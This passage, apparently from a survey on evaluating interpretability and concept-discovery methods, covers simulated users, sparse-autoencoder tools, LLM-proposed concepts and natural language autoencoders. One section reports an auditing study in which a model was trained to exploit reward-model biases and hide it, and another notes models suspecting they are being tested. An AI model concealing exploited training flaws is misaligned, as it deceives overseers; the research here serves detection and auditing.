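Participants in this study had to think of the concepts themselves. In a discovery loop, a person often only has to recognise a concept that the algorithm proposes. This is easier, so 0.39 would be a poor choice for the share of true proposals that a simulated user accepts. Raghavan and colleagues' study is closer to this situation. Their participants' choices had an average precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.65, measured against the 20 words that best predicted the topic in the full labelled collection. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents scored 0.35 and 0.38.

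One participant with no background in finance often misjudged whether a document was about company earnings, yet she found 14 of the 20 useful words and wrongly picked five others. She only had to judge whether a word would help to tell the documents apart, not whether it belonged to the concept. These figures show that people can guess which words are predictive, but are weaker evidence that they can define a concept accurately. Context also helped, as one participant did not realise that "ct" meant "cents" until she read the documents.

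People sometimes can't give an answer. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2019) showed five annotators the image regions behind a bird classifier's decisions and asked them to group and name the regions. For most of the 12 species, the annotators left roughly 20 to 40 percent of the regions unnamed, and they tended to skip the same ones. A realistic simulated user should therefore skip some features more often than others.

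### Testing understanding with sliders

A person can accept a feature without understanding it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) test understanding by asking people to use the features. A participant sees a starting image and a target image, and adjusts sliders, one for each dimension of a representation, until the two images nearly match. Someone who knows that one slider controls size and another controls rotation should finish quickly.

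They first tried the task on two artificial datasets, simple shapes and curves, whose five underlying properties they knew. When the sliders controlled these properties, participants completed 75 percent of the tasks for the shapes and 83 percent for the curves. Participants completed 15 and 34 percent when the sliders controlled the dimensions of an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then rebuilds them.

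Ross and colleagues compared this with a more common test, in which participants judged from example images whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high. This test did not reliably distinguish the two representations. In one version, participants scored 81 percent for the autoencoder on the curves and 65 percent for the true properties. They could often match pictures by eye without working out what a dimension meant, and the true properties had awkward cases, such as a wave shifted by almost a full cycle, which looks nearly unshifted. Asking people to match new inputs to a latent's most activating examples carries the same risk. An evaluator should first check that such a test can tell a known good representation from a known bad one.

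Excluding participants can also bias the result. In a later experiment with handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who failed all seven tasks, partly because some participants had overlooked one of the controls. This left 88 percent of participants for one ten-dimensional representation but only 42 percent for the ten-dimensional autoencoder. The exclusions probably made the autoencoder look easier to use than it was. The slider task is also practical only for small representations, since nobody can operate thousands of sliders.

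### User studies of tools for sparse autoencoders

Recent tools let people search the thousands of latents in a sparse autoencoder, but studies of these tools have mostly measured whether people liked them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, which ranks 6,144 latents by how they relate to a news classifier's predictions and errors. Five PhD students explored the classifier for 30 minutes and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. There were no planted concepts, so the study can't show whether the students interpreted the latents correctly. It does show how they could be misled by the short article snippets the tool displayed. The rest of the article had affected a latent's activity, so the latent might respond differently when a student tested the same snippet on its own.

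The user study of *ConceptViz* came closer to a recovery test. Its 12 participants had 20 minutes to find the latent most relevant to "negative emotions", and then explored a concept of their choice. The study reports interview comments and average ratings between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5, but not how many participants chose a suitable latent. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* demonstrates its tool on 36,864 latents through a worked example, without participants.

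Two studies of image models asked people about individual features. *FaCT* (2025) drew 200 of its model's concepts at random and divided the questions among ten groups, so each of the 38 respondents answered only 46. This is a good way to cover many features, but the respondents judged whether the concepts were interpretable, and an interpretable feature may not match a true concept.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a more demanding task, in which 21 people worked out from five images what a latent responded to and then predicted its activity. The study covered only two latents, one for tree branches and one for water, and took an average of 25 minutes. At that pace, one person would need 1,280 hours for all the latents in SAEfarer. Tests with people can therefore cover only a sample of latents. The evaluator should draw this sample at random, because this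 study took its two from the most active latents, which may be easier to interpret than the rest.

### How many answers are enough in theory

In *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, Kumar (2025) studied how many answers a learner needs from a teacher to recover a set of features. The teacher knows the features and compares mixtures of them, for example by saying that one mixture is closer to a second than to a third. The learner has no other information and picks any set of features that fits the answers.

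Comparisons of distance depend only on the features' lengths and the angles between them. If the features are the columns of a matrix D, the table Φ = DᵀD contains both. For two features, "smokes" and "lives alone", the table has three distinct entries, which are the squared lengths Φ₁₁ and Φ₂₂ and the overlap Φ₁₂. Suppose the teacher says that "smokes" at strength 1 moves the activations as far as "lives alone" at strength 2. Then Φ₁₁ = 4Φ₂₂. Suppose the teacher also says that both features together, each at strength 1, move the activations as far as "lives alone" at strength √5. Then Φ₁₁ + 2Φ₁₂ + Φ₂₂ = 5Φ₂₂, so Φ₁₂ = 0 and the features are at right angles. These two answers determine the table except for its overall scale, which can't be found from comparisons.

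With p features, the table has p(p+1)/2 distinct entries, so ten features may require 54 answers. If the features lie in only r dimensions, a teacher who can construct any mixture needs about

r(r+1)/2 + (p − r) − 1

answers. For ten features in four dimensions, this comes to 15: nine for the lengths and angles within the four dimensions, and six to identify the mixtures that have no effect. (A summary table in the paper prints +1 instead of −1, but only −1 agrees with the 54 answers needed when r = p = 10.)

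A teacher who may mix only two features at a time loses this shortcut and may need up to 55 answers. A teacher who can't construct mixtures and must use randomly sampled ones may need roughly as many. The number rises further if most features are absent from most samples, because informative combinations are then rare. In one of Kumar's experiments with ten features, each absent from 97 percent of samples, the result was poor with 55 samples and improved gradually as the number rose to 1,100.

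Kumar also tested the theory on a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents, trained on a 512-dimensional layer of a chess-playing network:

| Mixtures available to the teacher | Answers | Correlation with the true table |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 134,912 | 0.94 |
| At most two latents | 8,390,656 | 0.98 |
| Random sparse samples | 1 million | 0.72 |
| Random sparse samples | 4 million | 0.96 |
| Random sparse samples | 10 million | 0.97 |

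Even at the 2.8 seconds that Raghavan and colleagues' participants needed to judge a word, 134,912 answers would take 106 hours. People couldn't give these answers, because each one includes an exact ratio, such as the √5 above. In the experiments, a program with access to the true table supplied them. The table stays the same if all the features rotate together, so it does not generally reveal which direction in the network represents which concept. These numbers suggest that an interactive session should aim for a few chosen concepts rather than a whole dictionary, but they can't be used to predict the effort for methods that ask people about named concepts, where an answer carries different information.

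### Comparing methods on equal terms

Two methods that ask the same number of questions may take very different amounts of a person's time. In Raghavan and colleagues' study, participants took 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document. At those rates, forty questions would take about two minutes with words and nine and a half with documents. Evaluators should compare methods using equal amounts of a person's time, and report the number of questions as well.

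The minutes should include everything the person does, such as choosing seeds, reading examples and correcting earlier answers. In the software-testing study with reversed answers, the simulated person answered at most 20 labelling questions, but the mistake-finding method could then request any number of labels again. The simulation assumed that these new answers were right. The study counted the extra questions separately, so anyone comparing it with another method would have to add them to the 20.

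Two methods can have the same score at the end of the feedback budget even if one recovered most of the concepts much earlier. Suppose one method reaches a concept recall of 0.7 after ten answers, another reaches 0.3, and both reach 0.8 after 40. Only the first is useful to a clinician who stops early. The evaluator should therefore plot recovery against both the number of answers and the time in minutes. The plot should use inputs that the user has not labelled, since a method can score well on labelled inputs by storing the answers it received.

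Each curve should show the average and spread of results over several sets of seeds, with every method starting from the same sets. Real participants add another source of variation. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, had six people mark misleading concepts in bird classifiers, then retrained the classifiers using this feedback. For one type of model, accuracy on the hardest group of photographs averaged 51.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions. The original models came from three training runs, so this spread mixes differences between people with differences between runs. Having every person work on the models from all three runs would separate the two.

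The acceptance rate, the share of proposals that the user accepts, helps explain a curve. A low rate means that the method wastes questions and that a careless user will add many false codes, as in the example of the 40 codes. But a high rate can come from proposing near-duplicates of codes already on the list, which add little, so the rate is informative only alongside recovery.

A method should at least beat the same learner asking randomly chosen questions. This baseline can be very weak. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's restaurant data, 23 of 1,228 words belonged to "mention of service". Starting from one of those words as a seed, ten random proposals would find an average of 0.18 more. When true answers are this rare, the evaluator should add a second baseline that follows a simple, sensible rule, such as proposing the words most similar to the seed.

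As with k in Lage and Doshi-Velez's method, the evaluator must not use the scored concepts to choose how many questions to ask or when to stop. This mistake is easy to make with a simulated user, because the evaluator can rerun a session with every possible setting.

### Searching many candidates

Chance matches are also a risk when a user searches many features for ones related to the label. If a person tests 500 irrelevant directions at a significance level of 0.05, about 25 will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. That number should include every candidate the person or the tool examined, including those not reported, so the tool should keep a log. Ross and colleagues ran 435 tests and therefore required p-values below 0.00011. The differences in completion rate between the true properties and the autoencoder still met this threshold.

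This is strict for a search meant only to produce a shortlist. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) proposes instead controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the J p-values from smallest to largest, compares the j-th with jα/J, and accepts everything up to the last p-value at or below its limit. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.06 and 0.5 and α = 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure accepts the first three candidates, while Bonferroni accepts only the first.

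Janik and Sankaran tried a related method on a small network with artificial data. They drew 500 random directions, used the bulk of their scores to estimate what an uninteresting direction looks like, and flagged those that stood out. The flagged directions generally fitted the known boundaries between classes. Janik and Sankaran describe the approach as exploratory, since it suggests candidates but does not confirm a particular concept.

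Ranked lists need the same caution. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 10 percent of articles, and a tool ranks latents by the error rate on the articles that activate them. A latent that is active on only five articles has about a 0.9 percent chance of showing an error rate of 60 percent or more by luck. Among 1,000 such latents, eight or nine would probably rank near the top by chance. To guard against this, the evaluator can let the user search half of the data, then test the chosen candidates on the other half, correcting only for the number of candidates tested.

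## When a language model proposes the concepts

Searching one half of the data and testing on the other half also works when a large language model (LLM) does the search. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) builds a discovery loop around this split. The LLM proposes concepts as yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?", so nobody has to list the possible concepts in advance. It also answers the questions for every patient. But an LLM can propose irrelevant questions and misread notes, so the loop needs a way to override its questions and answers.

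### How held-out cases overrule the LLM

Before the loop starts, the LLM extracts key phrases, such as "diabetes", from each note and turns the most predictive ones into a first set of K questions. The loop then replaces one question at a time.

1. The algorithm drops one question and picks a random half of the patients.
2. It finds the key phrases that best predict the label in that half, given the remaining questions. The LLM uses these phrases to propose about ten replacements.
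3. The LLM answers the new questions for every patient.
4. The algorithm draws one of the replacements, favouring those that predict the labels well in the other half. It then accepts or rejects this replacement by comparing it with the dropped question on that other half.

With a single candidate, the chance of acceptance is

min(1, p(held-out labels | new set) / p(held-out labels | old set)),

where both models learn their weights from the first half. Suppose the old set gives each held-out patient's actual label a probability of 0.63 on average (a geometric mean), and the new set gives it 0.60. With 20 held-out patients, the ratio is (0.60/0.63)²⁰, so the algorithm still accepts the worse question 38 percent of the time. With 400 held-out patients, the chance is about three in a billion.

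The split is a compromise. An LLM that sees no data proposes many irrelevant questions, and the loop wastes time rejecting them. If the LLM saw all the data and the algorithm treated its proposals as conclusions from that data, the acceptance rule would accept every one.

Because acceptance is partly random, the loop returns several concept sets instead of one. If 15 of 20 sets contain a question about smoking, the method assigns a 75 percent probability that smoking belongs in the model. Feng and colleagues use these probabilities to compute concept precision and recall, so if smoking is a true concept, it counts as 0.75 of a recovered concept.

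### Five social factors and a simulated outcome

To test recovery, they took real hospital notes and simulated the label from five facts about each patient:

log-odds = 4·(unemployed) + 4·(retired) + 4·(alcohol) − 4·(smoking) + 5·(recreational drugs).

The alcohol, smoking and drug concepts cover both present and past use. The five concepts are true in the sense that they generated the labels, and their effects are very strong. A patient whose note mentions only alcohol has a 98 percent chance of a positive label, while one whose note mentions only smoking has a 2 percent chance. Few real risk factors separate patients this well, so the test is easier than a real one in that respect.

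Each model had six questions and trained on 100 to 800 notes. A learned question counted as a match if its answers had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with those for a true concept. Feng and colleagues then checked the matches by hand and found that the question and concept in every pair were closely related.

This rule is lenient. In the earlier example with current and former smokers, "smokes now" would match "has ever smoked" at a correlation of 0.74, while "has quit smoking" would not, at 0.38. "Has a cough" would match "smokes" at 0.79, and only the manual check could reject it. That check covered only pairs above the threshold, so it could catch false matches but not missed ones. The same LLM also supplied the answers for both concepts in each pair. If it misreads a note about smoking, it may make the same mistake on both questions, which raises their correlation.

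The method predicted the simulated label and recovered the true concepts better than two other LLM-based methods. One drafted its questions once from the key phrases, and the other repeatedly added questions based on a few misclassified patients. The paper plots concept precision and recall as curves but doesn't list the values. With 400 notes, the method predicted as well as a model given the five true concepts. As the number of notes grew, its predictions improved and its concept sets concentrated on the true concepts.

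As in Lage and Doshi-Velez's toy example, the labels depended only on the true concepts, so prediction and recovery could be expected to improve together. The final model, a logistic regression, also had the same form as the formula that generated the labels. Even so, with 800 notes, the learned sets still contained many versions of the smoking question that were nearly indistinguishable on the data. Feng and colleagues consider this ambiguity the right outcome.

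### What the convergence theorem promises

Feng and colleagues also prove that the loop converges, even if the LLM's proposals are poor or inconsistent. Under some technical conditions, as the number of patients grows, a loop that runs long enough spends almost all its time on the concept sets whose best model has the highest expected log-likelihood. The experiments used five passes through the questions, so they only approximate the theorem's conditions.

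The theorem therefore guarantees the concept sets that predict best, which are the true ones only if no other set predicts as well. In the simulation, all sets of six questions that contain the five true concepts tie for the best predictions, so the theorem does not determine the sixth question. An irrelevant sixth question would limit precision to 5/6, while a second question about smoking would count as another match.

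A false set can even predict better than the true one. In the hospital example, patients have an 80 percent chance of returning if they smoke, live alone or both, and a 20 percent chance otherwise. A logistic regression on the two true concepts can't reproduce this, because it adds their effects and gives patients with both a higher risk than patients with one. A regression on the single question "Does the patient smoke or live alone?" fits exactly. With two questions allowed, the theorem favours this combined question plus any other over the two true concepts. In the prompt they print, Feng and colleagues tell the LLM not to join two concepts in one question, which guards against this case.

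The researchers could not measure recovery of the true concepts on real data. They added four questions about clinical notes to a hospital's existing model for predicting which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64 (95 percent interval 0.58 to 0.70). Four clinicians rated how predictive each concept seemed on a scale from 1 to 3, and gave the new concepts an average of 2.5, compared with 2.1 or less for the other methods' concepts. The ratings show that experts found the concepts plausible, but an expert would probably also rate "smokes" highly in a hospital where smoking made no difference to readmission.

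The choice of LLM can change which method looks better. In tests on bird photographs using GPT-4o mini, the method that drafted its questions once was more accurate than the one that kept adding questions (64.0 against 53.8 percent). With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was less accurate (58.3 against 64.0 percent). Evaluators should therefore treat the LLM as part of the method and test more than one LLM.

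### Finding concepts by comparing pairs

An LLM can also look for concepts without any labels. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses an LLM to compare two texts at a time. For each pair, the LLM names the properties on which the texts differ and picks the text that shows more of each. A second LLM call groups differently worded versions of the same property into a shared list of features. A statistical model then combines the comparisons into a score for every text on every feature.

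The model assumes that a larger difference makes the LLM more likely to mention a feature, and more likely to pick the right text when it does. If Δ is the first text's score minus the second's, then

P(feature mentioned) = σ(log(2·cosh Δ) + γ),

P(first text wins, if mentioned) = σ(Δ + β),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The number γ describes how readily the LLM mentions this feature, and β describes its preference for whichever text comes first. With γ = −2, the LLM mentions the feature in 21 percent of pairs with equal scores and in 50 percent of pairs that differ by 2. With β = 0.5, the better text in such a pair wins 92 percent of the time when it comes first and 82 percent when it comes second. Fitting β keeps this bias out of the scores. The model also learns from silence, because a feature that the LLM doesn't mention probably differs little between the two texts. Finally, a filter removes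 features whose scores the verdicts do not determine reliably.

To test recovery, Arnaudo and colleagues generated 200 cover letters for a software job and planted 18 attributes in them, such as years of experience, the prestige of the applicant's school, and Python skills. Sixteen were targets and two were controls. The controls were the number of skills mentioned, which only summarises other attributes, and spelling errors, which they considered irrelevant to the job. The planted attributes are true in the sense that the letters were built to vary in them. Arnaudo and colleagues did not generate a hiring decision, so this tests only whether a method can find what is in the inputs.

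### Statistical and semantic recovery

A discovered feature tracks an attribute if their absolute correlation across the letters exceeds 0.4. Shuffled data gave correlations of up to about 0.15, so chance matches are unlikely. Statistical recovery is the share of attributes that at least one feature tracks.

A feature that tracks a real attribute may still have the wrong name. Suppose a method returns a feature called "education level" whose scores follow the prestige of the school. The method has found a real attribute, but a manager who relies on the name will misunderstand the model. Semantic recovery therefore also requires the names to match. Arnaudo and colleagues convert the names of features and attributes into vectors with a language model, pair them one to one by similarity, and keep only pairs that are more similar than 95 percent of the pairs the matching left out. An attribute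 counts as semantically recovered if the feature paired with it by name also tracks it.

They use two further scores for purity. A feature is attributable if it tracks an attribute and that attribute accounts for more than half of the feature's total squared correlation with all attributes. Leakage is the average absolute correlation between an attribute and the attributable features other than the one that tracks it best. A feature can be attributable even if it tracks two attributes. For example, a feature with correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with two attributes, and 0 with the rest, would count as attributable to the first, which accounts for 0.36 of the total 0.61.

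The main comparison was with direct extraction, in which GPT-5.4 reads all 200 letters at once and writes a list of features with scoring instructions. A cheaper model then scores the letters. Because the new method costs more, the direct methods were also run with a similar budget by repeating the scoring and averaging the results.

| Method | Cost | Tracked | Also named correctly | Average best correlation | Attributable features | Leakage |
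|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons and choice model | $3.45 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 0.850 | 16 of 21 | 0.090 |
| Direct extraction | $0.26 | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 0.732 | 13 of 21 | 0.109 |
| Direct extraction, repeated scoring | $3.42 | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 0.787 | 14 of 21 | 0.118 |
| Extraction from samples of 40 letters, repeated scoring | $3.27 | 12 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 0.737 | 11 of 23 | 0.113 |
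| Pairwise comparisons, repeated LLM scoring, no filter | $6.55 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 0.860 | 14 of 32 | 0.104 |

Repeated scoring did not recover the three attributes that direct extraction missed, because the LLM had not proposed a suitable feature for them. In the fourth row, the only feature that tracked one attribute had the wrong name.

The variant in the last row keeps all the features from the pairwise comparisons but replaces the choice model with direct scoring by an LLM. This variant still recovers all 16 attributes, so recall seems to come mostly from the comparisons. The filter and the choice model mainly improve purity. The filter alone leaves 14 attributable features out of 21, and adding the choice model's scores raises this to 16.

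These letters were a favourable test. A program assembled them from ten templates, usually giving each attribute its own phrase or sentence, and kept the attributes nearly uncorrelated. In hospital records, where smokers tend to cough, one feature could easily track both "smokes" and "has a cough", and readers would have to rely on its name to tell which one the method had found. The table also comes from a single run, though resampling supported the advantage over extraction from samples in tracking, attribution and leakage.

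### Online debates without known concepts

Arnaudo and colleagues then applied the method to ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Nobody knows the true list of properties that make a reply persuasive, so they could not measure recovery and used the features to predict which of two replies had changed the poster's mind. The method found 29 features, including "concrete illustrations" and "confrontational tone", and 16 remained after filtering.

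| Inputs to the prediction | Number | Accuracy on 800 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered features from earlier research | 3,205 | 63.8% |
| Features from pairwise comparisons | 29 | 62.6% |
| The same features after filtering | 16 | 62.1% |
| Features an LLM proposed without seeing any data | 16 | 61.3% |
| Features an LLM proposed from a sample | 42 | 59.9% |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.3% |

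Each figure has a 95 percent interval of about three points on either side, so the method's accuracy is comparable to that of the 3,205 hand-engineered features, with far fewer inputs. But it is also comparable to that of features an LLM invented without reading any of the debates. The accuracies alone therefore don't show whether reading the data helped, whereas on the cover letters the recovery scores clearly separated a good list of features from a poor one.

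The two lists did differ in redundancy. Under pairwise scoring, 16 features from the comparisons varied along about eight independent dimensions, while the features invented without data varied along about four. This suggests that the comparisons yielded a wider variety of properties, but not that these are the properties that persuade people.

### Agents that revise their explanations

For latents and neurons, the LLM has to describe something the network already contains. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an LLM agent that repeatedly tests and revises its description. The agent starts with a description based on the passages that activate a latent most. It writes 12 new passages that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the network, and scores the description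 on seven metrics. It then revises the description based on the weakest scores.

One latent first got a label about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting. After revision, the best description was informal French in technical troubleshooting. For another latent, descriptions about computer code, medical research and pharmacology all remained competitive, so the agent reported it as having several meanings.

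Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that a revised description ranked above the first attempt for 64 percent of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, they compared up to four revisions with one first attempt. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 percent of the time by chance, or 67 percent with only two revisions. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that revising helps, although they also report that improvements tended to appear in the first one or two rounds, when there were fewer revisions to compare.

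The same seven metrics also guide the revisions and are used to select the winning description, with no planted concept as an independent check. A description that is too narrow could therefore score well. For example, a latent that responds to all informal French might be described as responding to informal French about troubleshooting. Passages that fit this description would activate the latent, and English passages about troubleshooting would not, so the description would pass unless the agent also tried informal French about another topic, such as cooking. A fairer test would compare the first attempt with one final revision on passages the loop had never used, including some that fall just inside or just outside the description.

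### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test passages with reconstruction. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a few short paragraphs of text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into a vector AR(z). Training reduces the average squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖², which rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation.

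Both copies first learn from summaries that another LLM wrote. Without them, the descriptions can turn into gibberish. After this step, the descriptions typically explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and 60 to 80 percent after full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers this figure only slightly, so the information seems to be in the text's meaning rather than in a hidden code.

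Reconstruction is still a proxy metric, and it improved much more than accuracy did. In a classification test where the right answer was known, the accuracy of the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 percent during training. The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and their rate stayed roughly flat. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description included the name of a chronicle that was not in the passage. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more often true.

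Anyone can check a description's claims about the text, but not its claims about what the model is "thinking". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether descriptions could reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. They couldn't observe the suspicion directly, so they changed conditions that should raise or lower it. For instance, when they made test questions more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often or equally often. This supports using the frequency of such mentions to compare conditions, but it does not show that any single description is true.

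### Finding a motive that was planted on purpose

A stronger test uses a model whose hidden behavior is already known. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An LLM agent had to find the common cause of such habits.

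Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of its attempts when it could read the descriptions but not the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found one that mentioned known reward-model biases.

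The success rate is a downstream metric for the descriptions, but it is closer to concept recall than label accuracy is, because the agent has to name one planted concept. It shows that the descriptions sometimes contain true information that the agent could not easily get elsewhere, but not what share of the descriptions are true. An agent can succeed because of one useful phrase among many false claims, or fail because it overlooks a correct description. The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found, and they added nothing when the agent could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents.

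The grading also calls for some caution, because another LLM decided whether each report had identified the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adjusted this grader's instructions until it agreed with two authors' judgments of 22 reports, so that agreement is not an independent measure of its accuracy. They also added a rule giving credit for evidence from inside the model, which the earlier instructions had undervalued. The change seems reasonable, but their own method provides this kind of evidence.

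It is also unclear where the useful phrases came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the secret, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study. It might have decoded the motive from the activation, or it might have detected signs of a chocolate recipe and filled in the rest from its weights. Either would be enough for an auditor checking whether the secret is anywhere in the model, but only the first would correctly explain what that activation represents. Starting the verbalizer from a copy of Haiku that had never seen the invented documents would help distinguish the two.

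## Why accurate predictions do not show that the true concepts were found

A label predictor only has to output the right label, which it can do without the true concepts. On Yelp, for example, the topic model had the best label accuracy of the three concept methods but the worst concept accuracy. By contrast, the agent that searched for the planted motive had to name it, so its success was evidence about the descriptions it had read.

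A model can predict labels accurately without having found the true concepts, for several reasons. Its features may be mixtures of the true concepts, or may only correlate with them. The label may depend on only a few of the concepts, or the predicted concept values may contain extra information about the label. A test that detects one of these problems can completely miss another.

### Mixed features

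A linear predictor can do as well with the features "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" as with "cat" and "car". The same holds for any reversible linear mixture of the true concepts. Suppose the true concepts are a vector c and the method returns the features z = Mc, where M is an invertible matrix. If w·c is the best linear predictor, the weights wM⁻¹ give the same predictions from z, because (wM⁻¹)·(Mc) = w·c. With enough data, training will find these weights, so label accuracy is the same for every M.

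Suppose a method returns the sum and difference of two independent concepts, c₁ and c₂, which have the same variance v. A label that depends only on c₁ is perfectly predictable from these features, because half the sum plus half the difference is c₁. But the sum has variance 2v and covariance v with c₁, so its correlation with c₁ is only v/√(v·2v) = 1/√2, or 0.71. The other three pairings of a feature with a concept also have an absolute correlation of 0.71.

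The MCC is therefore 0.71. A match threshold of 0.5 would accept both features, giving perfect concept recall and precision, while a threshold of 0.8 would reject both. In general, an even mixture of k independent concepts has a correlation of 1/√k with each, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts even mixtures of up to four concepts.

The predictor gives the sum and the difference equal weight. A reader who mistakes these mixtures for c₁ and c₂ will therefore conclude that both concepts matter equally, although c₂ has no effect on the label.

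If the predictor can use only one feature, mixing the concepts affects the label score, but it can raise the score as well as lower it. Suppose both concepts follow bell curves centred on zero and the label is whether c₁ is positive. The sum c₁ + c₂ then predicts the label 75 percent of the time, while c₁ always predicts it. If the label is instead whether c₁ + c₂ is positive, the sum is always right and each true concept alone is right 75 percent of the time. The score is therefore higher for features that line up with the label, whether or not they are the true concepts.

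### Correlated stand-ins

In the hospital example, replacing "smokes" with "has a cough" lowered label accuracy by only three points. An evaluator can make the two features disagree more often by changing the mix of test patients while keeping the same rule for who returns. Both models below also use "lives alone".

| Test patients | Model with "smokes" | Model with "has a cough" |
|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 | 80% | 77% |
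| Half of smokers and half of non-smokers cough | 80% | 65% |
| Only the 50 patients on whom the models disagree | 80% | 20% |

Finding the 50 patients for the last row requires knowing who smokes and suspecting that the model uses cough as a stand-in for smoking. If the model had used nicotine-patch prescriptions instead, balancing the coughs might have revealed nothing. The test also can't detect a mixture of concepts, because the sum and difference of two concepts still determine both when the correlation between them changes.

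If two properties always occur together, no selection of real inputs can separate them. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found that bottleneck models can learn to use the right parts of an image if, among other conditions, the training data contains no concepts that always occur together.

With images, an evaluator can also remove the supposed evidence and check whether the concept's value drops. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) show a bottleneck model that correctly detects the inner side of a lampshade and a cat's leg, although its strongest evidence lies on the lamp's stem and the background, respectively. To train a model that avoids this, they replace the named part with a blurred, noisy patch and compare the drop in the concept's value with the drop after changing another part of similar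 size, since any damage to an image can change the value. An evaluator can test a model with the same comparison. If removing the stem lowers the value for "shade" more than removing the shade does, the model is using the stem as a stand-in.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had found similar misplacement with heat maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a value. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. The researchers caution that heat-map methods may not suit bottleneck models, so the removal test is stronger evidence.

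A stand-in can also be in the text that defines a concept. Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, studied a popular way of classifying pictures with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. The classifier compares each picture with texts such as "California gull, which has a long, black tail" and chooses the class whose texts fit best. High accuracy seems to imply that CLIP recognised the tail, so they changed the texts:

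| Text for each class | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 71.6% | 63.1% |
| Name and concepts from an LLM | 75.0% | 63.5% |
| Name and randomly shuffled concepts | 70.1% | 62.1% |
| Concepts from an LLM, no name | 22.1% | 5.3% |

On the bird images, nearly all of the accuracy comes from the class name. On ImageNet, the right concepts help a little, and 22.1 percent accuracy is far above chance for a thousand classes, so CLIP recognises some of the concepts. Shuffling the concepts is an easy check for any method that describes its features in words.

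Zang and colleagues also trained a classifier on bird concepts that an LLM had proposed without seeing images. It classified 68.5 percent of the birds correctly. But when annotators checked correctly classified birds, they found that only 24 percent of the most heavily weighted concepts described the picture. Choosing concepts that CLIP could recognise raised accuracy to 83.4 percent and the share of concepts that fit the picture to 67 percent.

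### Concepts that the label does not test

Suppose the hospital's list has ten true concepts, but returns depend only on "smokes" and "lives alone". A method that finds these two and fills the other eight places with random codes has a concept recall of 2 out of 10. It can still reach the highest possible label accuracy, because the predictor gives the random codes no weight. A good label score is therefore, at most, evidence about the concepts that the label depends on.

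An evaluator with the true concept values can check beforehand which concepts a label can be used to test, by training a predictor on all the true concepts and then retraining it with one left out at a time. In the two-concept hospital, leaving out "smokes" lowers label accuracy from 80 to 68 percent, and leaving out "lives alone" lowers it to 62. Leaving out an irrelevant third concept doesn't change accuracy, so the evaluator can't tell from label accuracy whether a method found it. If "has a cough" is also on the list, leaving out "smokes" lowers accuracy by only three points because the two concepts overlap, and the evaluator has to remove both to see how much the label depends on smoking.

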